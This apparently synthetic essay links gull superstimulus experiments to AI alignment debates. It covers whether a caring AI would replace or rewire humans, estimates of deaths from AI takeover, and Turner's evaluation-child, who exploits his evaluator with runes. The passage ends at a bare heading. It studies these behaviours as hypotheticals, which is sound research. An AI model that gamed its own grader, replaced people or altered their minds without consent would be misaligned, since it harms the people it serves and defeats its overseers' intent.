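# Reacting to a care target versus optimizing for it as the source of superstimulus risk

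## Superstimuli, and the difference between reacting and searching

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an object that triggers a response more strongly than the thing the response evolved or was trained for. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural surroundings. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers found that birds would sometimes prefer a painted dummy to the real egg or the real parent. Any agent that cares about something, whether a person or an artificial agent built to care about people, has to recognize that thing somehow. If its means of recognition are imperfect, something else may fit them better than the real thing does.

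An agent might have such a weakness all its life and never be harmed by it, because it never meets the object that exposes it. On one view, the danger begins when the agent itself, or an outside process such as a market, searches for whatever satisfies the care most. If that is right, it matters a lot whether an agent that searches would be protected by a detailed and accurate idea of what it cares about.

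### The experiments on gulls

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's lower bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. In work from 1950, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and compared how they pecked at each. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which hardly resembles a gull (Ross-Smith, 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*).

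Ross-Smith repeated the comparison on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, with 31 chicks of a related species, the lesser black-backed gull. The chicks had hatched in an incubator about a day earlier and had no experience of adult gulls. Each saw the striped rod and two card models of an adult's head, one in profile and one from below. In 30 seconds the chicks averaged 21.74 pecks at the rod, 17.13 at the profile and 16.23 at the view from below. They clearly preferred the rod, but they pecked at it only about 27% more than at the profile, and they kept pecking at the heads. Ross-Smith included the view from below because Tinbergen and Perdeck had guessed that the rod resembles the bill as a crouching chick first sees it, with the red spot stretched long and thin. The chicks pecked at that model no more than at the profile, which counts against the guess.

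In Tinbergen's older work on gulls, the data he first published showed that chicks preferred a black patch on the bill, although later writers often cite the work as proof that they prefer a red one to any other colour (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009, *Tinbergen revisited*). Tinbergen later blamed the result on having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures without running the experiment again. When ten Cate and colleagues ran it both ways, the chicks tired of the red model if they saw it more often, and preferred it to all the rest if they saw every model equally often. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, but peck counts also depend on how often the experimenter shows each model, as well as on what it looks like.

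Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, decorated some two hundred dummy eggs, including giant and square ones. The University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* recounts how he and his students swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. One measure was whether a gull would roll an egg back into the nest from outside it. Gulls ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but they went to great lengths to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. Between half and twice the normal length, larger dummies were retrieved more readily, with some pull back toward normal size that Baerends's group attributed to fear of the largest ones. The museum page gives colour and dots almost no role, but the group's detailed results gave them a larger one. Gulls retrieved green dummies more readily than brown ones, although brown is close to the natural colour, and they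 clearly preferred a green, densely speckled dummy one and a half times the normal size to a real egg. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a paper on how a jellyfish lures fish, repeats a version in which adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube. The cube is best left out of the argument because Baerends's gulls disliked square eggs.

### Who did the searching

In all of these experiments, the experimenter searched for the exaggerated object, not the animal. Before the main test, Ross-Smith had 54 chicks peck in turn at painted knitting needles of seven diameters, from 1 to 12 millimetres, and then ran trials with different numbers and widths of stripe. The final rod was 3 millimetres thick with 2-millimetre stripes. A chick on Flat Holm would never have come across such a rod, so its preference would have stayed hidden and done it no harm.

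In the wild, gulls typically encounter objects more like pebbles than superstimuli. In some colonies in Washington State, up to 10% of ring-billed gull nests contained pebbles or other round objects that the adults treated much as they treated eggs. These nests were most common where pebbles littered the ground, so how often the gulls make this mistake depends on the objects around them.

Suppose a caretaker, either a person or a machine, loves children. Children are the *care target*, which is what the caretaker's care is supposed to be about. The caretaker recognizes them through a *care concept*, an internal representation that also scores how well a given object fits. *Concept richness* is how many features of the care target the concept captures, and how accurately. A concept that covers how children learn, sulk, get ill and grow up is much richer than a poor one made up of big eyes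 and a high voice.

Suppose first that the caretaker is a *reacting agent*, one that applies its care concept to whatever it happens to meet. On its way to work at a nursery, it sees a large-eyed doll in a shop window. Its care concept misfires and it feels drawn to the doll for a few seconds, then walks on to the nursery.

The situation changes if a toy company tests ten thousand designs of robot child on people who love children and sells the one they are slowest to put down. The caretaker is the same as before and still only reacts, but an *outside optimizer* now chooses what the caretaker encounters. An outside optimizer is a process, other than the agent itself, that searches for what triggers the agent's response. The gull chicks are another example, with Tinbergen and Ross-Smith as the outside optimizer, and so are the songbirds that feed a cuckoo chick.

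Finally, suppose the caretaker has a workshop and plenty of time. It compares designs by how much love they would evoke and builds the best one. This is a *searching agent*, one that looks for, or builds, whatever its care concept scores highest. A law against manipulative toys would protect the caretaker in the second case, but it wouldn't help here because nobody is exploiting the caretaker. Every gain in the caretaker's own intelligence also makes its search more thorough.

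The *maximal satisfier* is the available option that scores highest on the care concept. *Search strength* is how many options an agent or process compares before choosing one, or how efficiently it explores them. Suppose, for illustration, that one object in a million outscores every real child on the caretaker's concept. A caretaker who meets a thousand objects at random has about one chance in a thousand of seeing such an object. A search through ten million designs, using the same flawed concept, will find about ten of them and pick the best.

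### Two ways for care to miss

The caretaker could end up with the robot in two quite different states of mind.

The caretaker might believe the robot is an abandoned toddler. Once somebody opens the back panel, the caretaker is horrified and goes to find a real child. The robot in this case is a *fooling input*, an option that scores highly under the concept but that the agent would reject if it knew the facts. Machine-learning researchers usually call this an adversarial input.

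Or the caretaker might know that the robot is a machine and prefer it anyway, because it always acts delighted when picked up and will never leave home. The robot is then an *endorsed replacement*, an option the agent prefers despite knowing it is not the original care target.

A richer concept should help with the fooling input, since a fake has to pass every check the concept contains. Tinbergen's (1948) *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* describes a digger wasp that hunts honeybees in stages. Any moving object of about the right size, even a stone on a thread, makes the wasp hover beside it. The wasp pounces only if the object also smells of bee, which rules out the stone but not a stick shaken up with dead bees. It stings only after a further cue, probably touch, which rules out the stick too. The wasp's checks are very simple, yet each added check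 rules out some fakes, so a concept with thousands of accurate features ought to rule out a great many.

None of this helps against the endorsed replacement, because the caretaker has made no mistake of fact. It may represent the difference between a child and a machine perfectly and still give that difference little weight against the robot's appeal. To protect the children, the caretaker would have to give great weight to their being real children, which depends on what it values, not on how well it can tell a child from a copy. By the caretaker's own values nothing has gone wrong, but the children in the nursery, or whoever built the caretaker to look after them, would disagree.

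The gull results are hard to classify, because nobody can explain the rod to a chick and see whether it stops pecking. The chicks may not even be treating the rod as a parent. Ross-Smith cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller in which chicks gave peeping calls at models that looked like real heads but were nearly silent with rods, which they pecked vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. Ross-Smith's own feeding trials partly support this, since chicks chose food items that were red, thin or striped, as the rod is. If Conover and Miller are right, the most famous superstimulus works as an especially attractive imitation of a worm, and it gives less evidence about misdirected attachment than its reputation suggests.

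### The claim and the objection behind it

With the terms in place, the claim can be set out in steps.

1. A care concept matches its care target imperfectly, so some possible objects that are not the target score higher on the concept than the target does.
2. Such objects are rare among the things an agent meets in surroundings like those in which its concept formed.
3. A reacting agent therefore seldom meets one, unless an outside optimizer puts it there.
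4. A search for whatever scores highest moves toward the maximal satisfier, and gets closer as search strength grows.
5. When the range of options is very large, the maximal satisfier is probably not the care target.
6. Richness makes fooling inputs rarer without removing them all, and does nothing about endorsed replacements.
7. So the main danger comes from search, whoever does the searching, and a rich concept does not by itself protect an agent that searches against it.

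The second step is an empirical generalization that can fail. If the gulls were moved to a beach covered in pebbles, an agent that only reacts would get into trouble without any search. The fourth step is unobjectionable as a claim about searches, but it applies to an agent's own planning only if the agent looks for high scores on its concept, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that caring about something need not work that way. The argument depends mostly on the fifth and sixth steps. Someone could deny the fifth by describing a concept that gives decisive weight to a feature only living children have, and an agent that never misjudges that feature. Whatever best satisfied the concept would then be a child.

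The claim arose in response to the objection that the animal cases have no bearing on AI because animals recognize things so crudely. The facts about animals support this objection. Tinbergen described how, in innate behaviour, an animal responds to a few features, which he called sign stimuli, and ignores the rest even when its senses detect them. A male robin will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Gulls will try to incubate many rounded objects besides eggs. Macmillan's textbook page *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* suggests that this is because genes are unlikely to be able to program the recognition of a complex stimulus. An AI system trained on human data would instead learn its concept of a child from an enormous body of writing and pictures showing children in all kinds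 of moods and circumstances. Such a concept has no single feature to exaggerate. On this argument, a system whose care relied on that concept would be no more fooled by a super-child than a human parent is by a doll.

Tinbergen's paper contains an animal version of the argument. He observed that learned reactions respond to much more complicated situations than innate ones do, often down to minute details. His best example is Seitz's work on a species of cichlid fish. A male that Seitz reared in isolation would court very simple models, including a silvery ball. Males that had grown up among their own kind courted only live females, and no dummy Seitz made, however accurate, worked on them. Experience had made males more selective about what they courted, but the same normally reared males still fought very simple imitations of a rival. Tinbergen called the evidence for the general rule "relatively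 scanty".

Learned responses can also favour exaggerated stimuli. Psychologists have long studied this effect, called peak shift, which Ross-Smith reviews. If an animal is rewarded for responding to one colour of light and not to another, it will respond most strongly to a colour it has never seen, which lies beyond the rewarded colour on the side away from the unrewarded one. Some researchers consider this and the innate kind of superstimulus to be essentially the same phenomenon. Peak shift is evidence against the idea that a concept is safe because it is learned. It is weaker evidence about whether a rich concept is safe, because the typical experiment varies only one dimension and a concept with thousands of features might behave differently.

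Seitz's fish are better evidence on richness, and this limited evidence favours the objector. But the fish only reacted, and the only search for dummies that would exploit their reactions was by one biologist making them by hand. Nobody produced thousands of variants from the dummies that drew even slight interest, and the fish could not design a more attractive female themselves.

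## What an agent that maximizes its care would choose

Unlike Seitz's fish, a capable AI system could design new things to care about. Alignment researchers have argued for some years about what it would design if it cared about people at all.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, set off the argument with posts holding that concern for other beings does not come free with intelligence. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that an AI which had taken over the world might still be slightly kind, and that slight kindness could be enough to keep people alive. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI's kindness would probably not stay aimed at people. A LessWrong user called Raemon later collected these exchanges, and invited new replies, in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly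 'nice'?*

### Why existing people would probably lose the comparison

Habryka's objection comes closest to the idea of a superstimulus, and he uses the word. He expects an AI that extends consideration to something human-like to take a "superstimuli-human-ideal" as its reference point, and to find that ideal a better object of kindness than existing people. He suggests, as a very speculative example, that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better suited than any person to producing internet text. Few such ideals would count as human by his standards, even if they did by the AI's.

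In one of the new answers in the LessWrong thread, Thane Ruthenis describes how an agent might remake what it cares about. "Niceness" and "a human" are compound concepts, so an agent can take them apart and reassemble the pieces into something that scores at least as well with whatever part of the agent responded to the original. Someone can love a thing as a whole and still want to change nearly every part of it. Ruthenis's first analogy is a person who loves their homeland. If that person could rewrite the national culture in every detail, they would keep what they like and change a great deal else, and other patriots might find the result abhorrent. People who love dogs might likewise make them prettier or more obedient.

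In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, argue that people will flourish only if an AI cares about exactly that, because flourishing people are the most efficient solution to very few problems. They add that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. An AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve might keep humanity, but in an edited form that suited it better. They also imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but in the example, maximizing a concept of human value rich enough to lack only one feature still leads to disaster.

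On its own, the efficiency argument is weaker than it sounds. Most problems have nothing to do with people, so people are not their best solution. But if an agent's problem is to make people flourish, flourishing people are the only solution. The argument therefore first needs Habryka's or Ruthenis's step, which is to show that the AI's care gives it some other problem to solve, one that existing people happen to solve fairly well.

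All three versions depend on how hard it is to be a maximum. An existing person maximally satisfies a care concept only if no change to that person would raise the score. Suppose the concept rates beings on warmth, curiosity, good humour and forty other features, and a typical person averages 70 out of 100. That person comes top only if the agent could build nothing that scores higher overall. Evolution shaped people under constraints unrelated to the concept, such as scarce food and the width of the birth canal, so people are very unlikely to sit exactly at its peak. Adding more accurate features doesn't change this much, since a real person can fall short of what is possible on each of those too. The exception would be a feature that the agent cannot build into anything new.

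### Replacement without a mistake

A being that the agent builds because it outscores real people is an endorsed replacement, so protecting the agent against deception would not save those people. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, asks whether an AI that valued human flourishing would edit itself to believe, falsely, that people were flourishing. He thinks it wouldn't. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, somebody who loved the moon would not make themselves believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling was the moon. They would judge that plan by their current values, which concern the real moon. One reader replied that people fail at this all the time. Even if Byrnes is right, his argument rules out only fooling inputs like the paper circle, not endorsed replacements. A moon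 lover with enough power might still polish the moon, or decide that a larger one would be better.

Habryka thinks an agent might also come to see its old care as resting on a confused idea. He says someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that people of the future do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. He expects an AI to abandon notions such as "agent", "existing" and "preferences" in the same way once it has better ones. Another participant in the LessWrong thread imagines three-year-olds who are building an AI and debating whether it will be kind to stuffed animals. On this view, it won't be, because minds rightly outgrow kindness to stuffed animals, and they might rightly outgrow kindness to kittens too.

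These comparisons are less convincing than Ruthenis's homeland example because the care in them depended on a false belief, whereas the patriot who rewrites a culture has no false beliefs to lose. People stopped providing for sky gods because they concluded that there weren't any, and children stop worrying about a toy's feelings when they learn that it has none. An AI that studied humanity would learn that people exist and that they mind being killed. For the comparisons to work, the AI would have to discover something that makes people much more like toys than they seem, and neither writer says what that might be. The participant who raised the stuffed animals admits to having no worked-out account of what growing up is.

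### Christiano's cows and Soares's fish

Christiano thinks all this misdescribes kindness, by which he means respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. In his view, people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, as well as enjoying how cows look. If they only enjoyed the look, some highly optimized cow-shaped object might serve them better. But because they also care about the cow, they try to understand its preferences and avoid doing things to it that it would find perverse if it understood what was being done.

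Christiano claims only a tiny amount of this kindness. He argues that people would together spend far more than a millionth of their resources on such creatures, and that people are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed. People's values are also made up of many separate preferences, and the more of these a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

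One reader objected to the example of cows, pointing out that people slaughter farm animals by the billion because they prefer the taste of meat to that of a plant-based burger. Another replied that most people would choose steak that required no slaughter if it tasted as good and cost no more. That is probably true, but it suggests that the example is evidence of only weak care, since people set aside their kindness to cattle for a modest difference in taste or price.

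Soares doubted that people are kind even in Christiano's limited sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them rise to something greater and learn the meaning of friendship. On this view, a tiny budget doesn't protect the fish, because an agent has no reason to spend even a millionth of its resources on one thing if it could get something it likes better for the same amount.

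Christiano replied that ordinary helpers don't behave like that. If the creatures really dislike the help on offer, a normal person tries something else. Some utilitarians might, without reflection, impose a future that the beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but most people would consult the beneficiaries and drop the plan when they objected. A helper who respects the creatures' autonomy and expressed wishes avoids the worst outcomes without needing a deep theory of what they would want if they were wiser.

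Soares then described a different danger, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences endorse every step of the help they receive but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. He also conceded that he now saw at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unfriendly AI keeping existing people around and warping them instead of killing them. By this stage, he and Christiano were arguing more about AI altering people than about AI replacing them.

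Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that if care for existing beings dissolves under reflection, as Habryka's view holds, then humans who reflected for long enough would choose to end humanity and use the resources for something else. Greenblatt finds this implausible. He might agree to end spare copies of himself, but he would want to keep alive anyone who objected to dying. He also expects many humans or aliens to make trades and commitments before they have finished reflecting, so preferences that reflection would remove could still affect what happens. Habryka thinks it may be kinder, by his own standards, to give no special weight to whoever happened to be alive in 2022, and he doesn't see this as giving up kindness for something else.

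Vladimir Nesov, another participant, would drop the language of preferences. His rough first version of respect for a weaker being is strict non-intervention, in which the stronger party treats the being and its surroundings as a closed system, gives it some computing power and lets it run. He argues that talk of preferences pushes an agent to look for ways to intervene and to capture all the value it can. An agent that followed Nesov would not score different futures for people, so it would have nothing about them to maximize, but it also wouldn't help them. Nesov accepts that a closed system can still ruin itself, and gives the danger humanity now faces from AI as an example.

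### Care for a type and care for individuals

Christiano and Habryka have different forms of care in mind. The two lead to much the same behaviour in everyday surroundings, but to different behaviour once an agent searches. For example, an AI might have room for ten beings. Ten people exist, and each scores 70 on the AI's care concept, but the AI could also build beings that score 95.

1. If the AI cares about whatever fits its description of a person, anything it could put in the ten places is an option. The existing people total 700 and the built beings 950, so it replaces the people.
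2. If it cares about these ten people in particular, the list of who counts is complete before the search begins. A built being adds nothing to the total, however high it would have scored, and the AI has no reason to look for replacements.
3. The AI must still decide what happens to the ten. It can leave them alone, for 70 each. It can give them what they ask for, which brings them to 80. Or it can alter their brains so that they are delighted with whatever they already have, which brings them to 99.
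4. The AI alters their brains.

The figures are invented, but there is a reason for the order of the last two options. An agent can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference itself, and if it can edit minds, the second will often be easier. The changes could also go beyond mood. If the AI has a loose idea of what makes somebody the same person, it can improve each of the ten in small steps until they match the beings it would otherwise have built, so care for individuals would lead to the same result as care for a type.

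In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt counts as dead anyone whom an AI changes, without informed consent, into an extremely different person or in a way that person would consider as bad as dying. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everybody's brain to approve of it. Humans are prominent in AI training, so a misaligned system might develop strong preferences about them. He thinks this unlikely, and estimates that an AI's active wish to kill people or do something equivalent to them adds about an 8% chance of mass fatalities if AIs take over.

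The obvious fix is to judge every outcome by the preferences people have now, before the AI changes them. Rewiring people would then score badly, because most people don't want it. But the AI would also hold people to their present preferences permanently. Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however restrictive those values become. Soares had earlier asked Christiano whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

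The AI might instead go by what people would want on reflection, but it would then have to choose a kind of reflection. Ruthenis lists several things that "a person's values" could refer to, including their urges at this moment, what they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, and the result of a much longer process, which would depend on how somebody set it up. Each reading has its own maximum, and he suggests that an AI that chose the urges of the moment might copy everybody's present mental state, frozen in bliss, across the universe.

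In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Vincent Conitzer puts humans in the stronger position and asks what it would mean for them to be aligned with ants. They would do what the ants want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants. This removes the danger that the humans impose their own idea of a good life, but Conitzer sees a flaw in one version of it. The humans in that version fail to keep a disease from spreading, which they could have done if they had spent some time learning about the world.

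Christiano's helper would ask first, which rules out many actions. Requiring consent works best as a limit on what the AI may do, separate from anything the AI is trying to increase. If each yes instead adds to the AI's score, the AI will search for the wordings, moments and sequences of small requests that most reliably get a yes. An optimizer would then be choosing the steps for Soares's creatures, who agree to every step and regret where they end up.

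An agent could also avoid this problem by not looking for the best option. One participant in the LessWrong thread observes that people could argue for a long time about whether helping fish means giving them pleasure, keeping them in something like their natural habitat, or interfering with them as little as possible. Yet it is easy to find an action that is better than killing the fish under all of these interpretations, and an agent content with such an action would not have to decide which interpretation was right. This is a good argument that a little care could prevent the worst outcome, but a much weaker one that people would live well, because "better than killing them" is a low standard.

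### A parent, a dog lover and a conservationist

A parent who loves a daughter would not exchange her for a cleverer and sunnier girl, even though the parent can see that the other girl is cleverer. Ruthenis accepts that love between people is an exception to his argument, since most people wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them even if they could.

But parents alter their children all the time, with braces, piano lessons and changes of school. They are limited partly by their own lack of power and partly by the child's ability to refuse. Ruthenis thinks people learned to care well only because, over generations, those who received bad care objected and had some power to make their carers listen. He guesses that a medieval person with superhuman powers would make their loved ones miserable. This matters for a proposal by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In *Human-AI Mutualism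 Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) summarizes Hinton's view as the claim that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Maternal love is a good model for an AI that should not replace people, but it is less reassuring as a model for how an AI might alter them, because a baby can hardly object.

A dog lover will refuse to swap an ageing dog for a better-behaved puppy. But when the old dog dies, the same person looks for a certain type of dog, perhaps a small one that is good with children. Their care for a type guides each replacement, and after enough replacements it determines what dogs there are. Human generations are replaced too, so an AI that cared only about the people now alive would protect them, but its care would not limit what it did with everyone born later.

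The conservationist looks like the easiest of the three to satisfy with a replacement, because conservationists mostly care about populations and will cull some deer to save a forest. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that even conservation-minded people, if they could, might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetize animals that larvae eat alive. Many conservationists probably would. Others would refuse because they want a forest that nobody has designed. No search could produce a substitute that satisfied them, even a forest with more species and less pain, because the result would still be designed.

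This last conservationist cares about a type and still won't accept a replacement, so whether an agent accepts replacements does not depend exactly on whether it cares about individuals or types. An agent stops searching for replacements when it gives decisive weight to some feature that it cannot build into anything new, such as being this particular child or having an undesigned past. Valuing an undesigned past also rules out alteration, which has the same drawback as Nesov's proposal, since a consistent conservationist would let the larvae go on eating animals alive.

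### How much care would be enough

Even an AI that cares about existing people and has no wish to change them must care enough to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks very little care would be enough. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, counting both its own preferences and possible compensation from other powerful beings that care about humans. He expects this small motive to be insufficient in roughly a fifth of cases, for instance because the AI is impatient or competes with other AIs. After adding deaths during the takeover and deaths from active malice, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance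 of extinction.

Mohseni reaches a much more demanding result, using a model in which an AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times the output it gets toward its own goal, plus α times the human payoff, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the AI cares about people. In the simplest case, the AI needs nothing from people and can dictate the division. It gives people another unit only if α times what they gain is at least (1 − α) times what its goal loses. Let R be the ratio of the goal's loss to people's gain from that unit, measured at the share that leaves people exactly as well off as before AI. The AI gives them that share only if α is at least R/(1 + R). When R is 1, α must be at least 0.5, and when R is 99, at least 0.99. Mohseni assumes that R rises without limit as AI grows more capable, so the care required approaches 1. The particular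 values of α depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, as Mohseni points out, but the limit does not.

These results are compatible because the two writers ask different questions about different agents. Greenblatt asks what would keep people alive, and his slightly caring AI is willing to set aside a tiny share of its resources for them. Mohseni asks what would leave people as well off as before, and in Mohseni's model the AI's care competes for every unit of resources with a goal that can always use more. "Cares a little" accurately describes both AIs. Mohseni also makes favorable assumptions about the AI. Its care attaches directly to the human payoff, and it chooses only how to divide the resources, so it can neither replace people nor alter them.

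### Which motive training would produce

This kind of reasoning works out what an agent with a given motive would do. Even when it is rigorous, it can't establish which motive training will give an AI, and most of the disagreement about how likely all this is comes from that question. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness was shaped by details of ancestral life and of the human brain, and that different details would probably have produced something that isn't kind in any way that matters. Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson from such details. If someone can list ten separate features of human history that each made people kinder, then kindness has many possible sources, and other minds will probably have some of their own. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* goes further and treats the wish to fulfil others' preferences as a natural kind. It argues that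 an AI has to simulate people well to follow their instructions, and that a mind that can simulate what people want already has most of what it needs to want to provide it.

Seth Herd, also writing in the LessWrong thread, objects that the original exchange considered all possible minds, when the first very capable systems will probably be language models trained on human writing and human feedback. He thinks such training makes a slightly nice AI substantially more likely. Another participant doubts that a language model's kind-looking output comes from a preference for being kind. Neither argument establishes whether any such kindness would attach to particular people or to a description of people. Greenblatt thinks harmful fixations on humans are less likely because an AI that reflected would probably endorse something less specific than caring about the state of the people now alive.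 But the hopeful case requires a lasting attachment to those people, and the same reasoning counts against that too.

People's estimates are guesses, and they differ widely. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that training would make an AI care about existing people at about 1%. If a misaligned AI did end up with some human-related goal, the reader put the chance that the result would be crude simulated humans praising the AI's work around the clock at 99%, which the reader called a made-up number.

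In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith grants that Yudkowsky and Soares's worry has real force but argues that developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term aims people would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He finds the worry least pressing for systems of intermediate ability, which he expects to help with later safety research.

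## Whether planning agents search against their own concepts

The caretaker with a workshop compares designs by how much love each would evoke, and ends up building a robot. But every capable agent compares options, even one that only plans a nursery's week. If comparing plans means searching for whatever scores highest on the agent's care concept, then every good planner is a searching agent and becomes more dangerous as its planning improves.

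Alex Turner denied this in a series of essays from 2022, one written with Garrett Baker. He argued that an agent can plan very well without looking for options that merely score well on its own evaluation, and that most real agents, including people, plan this way.

### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She wants him to take his education seriously, and she has two unrealistic options. She can make him care extremely strongly about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

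Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. Every day he uses it to rate plans for hard work and good behaviour, and he picks the plan with the highest total. At first this makes him an excellent pupil. Then he notices his mother's crush on the gym teacher, because the model rates plans that keep him near the gym teacher slightly too high. He works a bit less and spends a bit more time around the gym. Once he is far cleverer, he discovers that if he writes a certain string of runes on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He wants only a high rating, so he has no reason to reject this plan.

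Value-child also evaluates plans and drops any that he predicts would involve slacking. But his goal is to do the work, and scribbling runes isn't work.

Turner calls the first boy's kind of motive *grader-optimization*. A grader-optimizer's main or only aim is to find plans that some evaluator, the grader, rates as highly as possible. The grader can be another person, a formula or a part of the agent's own mind. Someone is a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life is to find the plan that he himself would rate as most fun, but not if he just thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. The term describes what an agent wants after training, so it doesn't cover every agent trained with grades.

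The caretaker in the workshop is a grader-optimizer that uses its own love as the grader. A caretaker more like value-child would ask what the children in the nursery need, and might never think of designing a more lovable child.

Turner thinks a richer concept would not make the grader-optimizer safe. He put about 95% probability on nobody ever training a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% on this holding even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He expects trouble even with goals as simple as planting flowers or petting dogs, which suggests to him that the complexity of human values is not the problem. One reader offered a counterexample of a grader that nothing can fool. It gives one point for chewing bubble gum on a certain chair in an exactly specified way, and zero for everything else. Turner accepted the example, but replied that such a grader only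 lists plans its makers had already thought of. They lose that safety once they want the agent to find a plan they couldn't have specified.

Another of Turner's thought experiments concerns two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, but that an AI aiming for high evaluations of how many diamonds its plans produce would make none. All three have different goals, so a small imperfection in values can't explain why the AI fails. It fails because its goal is high evaluations, which are a different kind of thing from diamonds.

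The example is persuasive about evaluations, but both people prefer things that are clearly diamonds. Similarly, two caretakers would both look after children even if one was fonder of shy children and the other of boisterous ones. Superstimuli cause trouble for an agent that draws the boundary of its category in the wrong place, which neither diamond lover does.

### How value-child plans

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's was possible, since planning seems to require ranking plans and choosing the highest-ranked one. Turner responded with a detailed account, which he calls speculative, of the boy's first day at school with his new values.

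The boy's friends greet him and start talking about Fortnite, a video game. He cringes slightly because he predicts that the talk will make him daydream in Mr. Buck's math class and learn less. He cares about this, so he looks for the causes of the low forecast and traces the daydreaming to the conversation. He also finds a prediction from before his values changed, that he will pay only token attention in class anyway. He now expects to try to concentrate, so he redoes the forecast and concludes that the game would still distract him. The cause he can control is the company he is in, so he asks a friend about the third math problem and starts walking away.

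He noticed that he was going to fall short and removed the cause, without ever asking which of all possible plans he would rate highest.

The account rests on shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. In this theory, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of a few thousand small dispositions, such as grabbing candy when it is in view. If one of them disappears, the person still likes candy. Turner concludes that values need not be flawless, because they direct the agent's search and no part of the agent searches for their flaws. An agent that can predict its own thinking also has a reason to avoid such a search. An AI that wants diamonds can foresee that dwelling on a mind designed to trick it would produce no diamonds, so it works on better ways to synthesize them.

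This is a good answer to the worry about self-deception, but a weaker one to the worry about superstimuli. Turner sketches code, which he says leaves a lot out, for a diamond-loving agent that starts from an empty plan and samples five changes to it. The agent predicts the consequences of each change, scores them with its "diamond shard", adopts a change that raises the score, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Because the shard scores predicted futures, it gives a low score to a future in which the agent wrongly believes it has diamonds, but it would give a very high score to one full of objects that activate the agent's diamond concept more strongly than diamonds do. Turner lists this outcome among the failures of an agent that searches all possible plans using a human-like concept of diamonds. The agent in his sketch optimizes the same score in small steps, and how high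 a score it reaches depends on how long it searches and which changes it samples.

Part of value-child's safety therefore comes from how little he searches. Turner more or less accepts this. He grants that nobody can entirely avoid the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the best-looking of many options to be one the agent has overrated. If he were choosing among three research directions and was grumpy when he considered the second, he might wrongly reject it, but he wouldn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

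### Mistakes and motivated reasoning

The commenter tailcalled imagined value-child making a fatal mistake. The boy reads some popular neuroscience and learns that surgeons can treat various conditions. He reasons that he gets distracted partly because nobody has operated on his brain to make him more hardworking. He overestimates what an amateur can do, so he asks a friend to operate, and the operation kills him.

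Turner agreed that this could happen. He claimed only that value-child doesn't seek out such errors, whereas evaluation-child does. That should make them much rarer, but the example suggests that frequent untested options would make them common again. The boy went wrong when a book gave him an option that nothing in his experience had tested, and a capable AI would come up with such options all the time in its ordinary work, without trying to fool itself.

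Turner himself raised another difficulty, that one motive can produce plans slanted to appeal to another. In his example, a person's desire for luxury goods produces a plan to buy a golden laptop. The plan emphasizes that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people, because this appeals to the person's altruism. In people, this is usually called motivated reasoning. Turner thinks it should disappear once an agent is smart enough for its motives to reach a bargain.

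Turner gives little argument for this, and clever people still seem to have the habit. Until the bargain is in place, something else in the agent is optimizing against its care. A caretaker that also wanted to save money might keep revising its plans for the nursery until it found a very cheap one that still satisfied its care. Turner also concedes that someone who wanted value-child to work less, and controlled what he observed, could fool him.

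### Shah's objection

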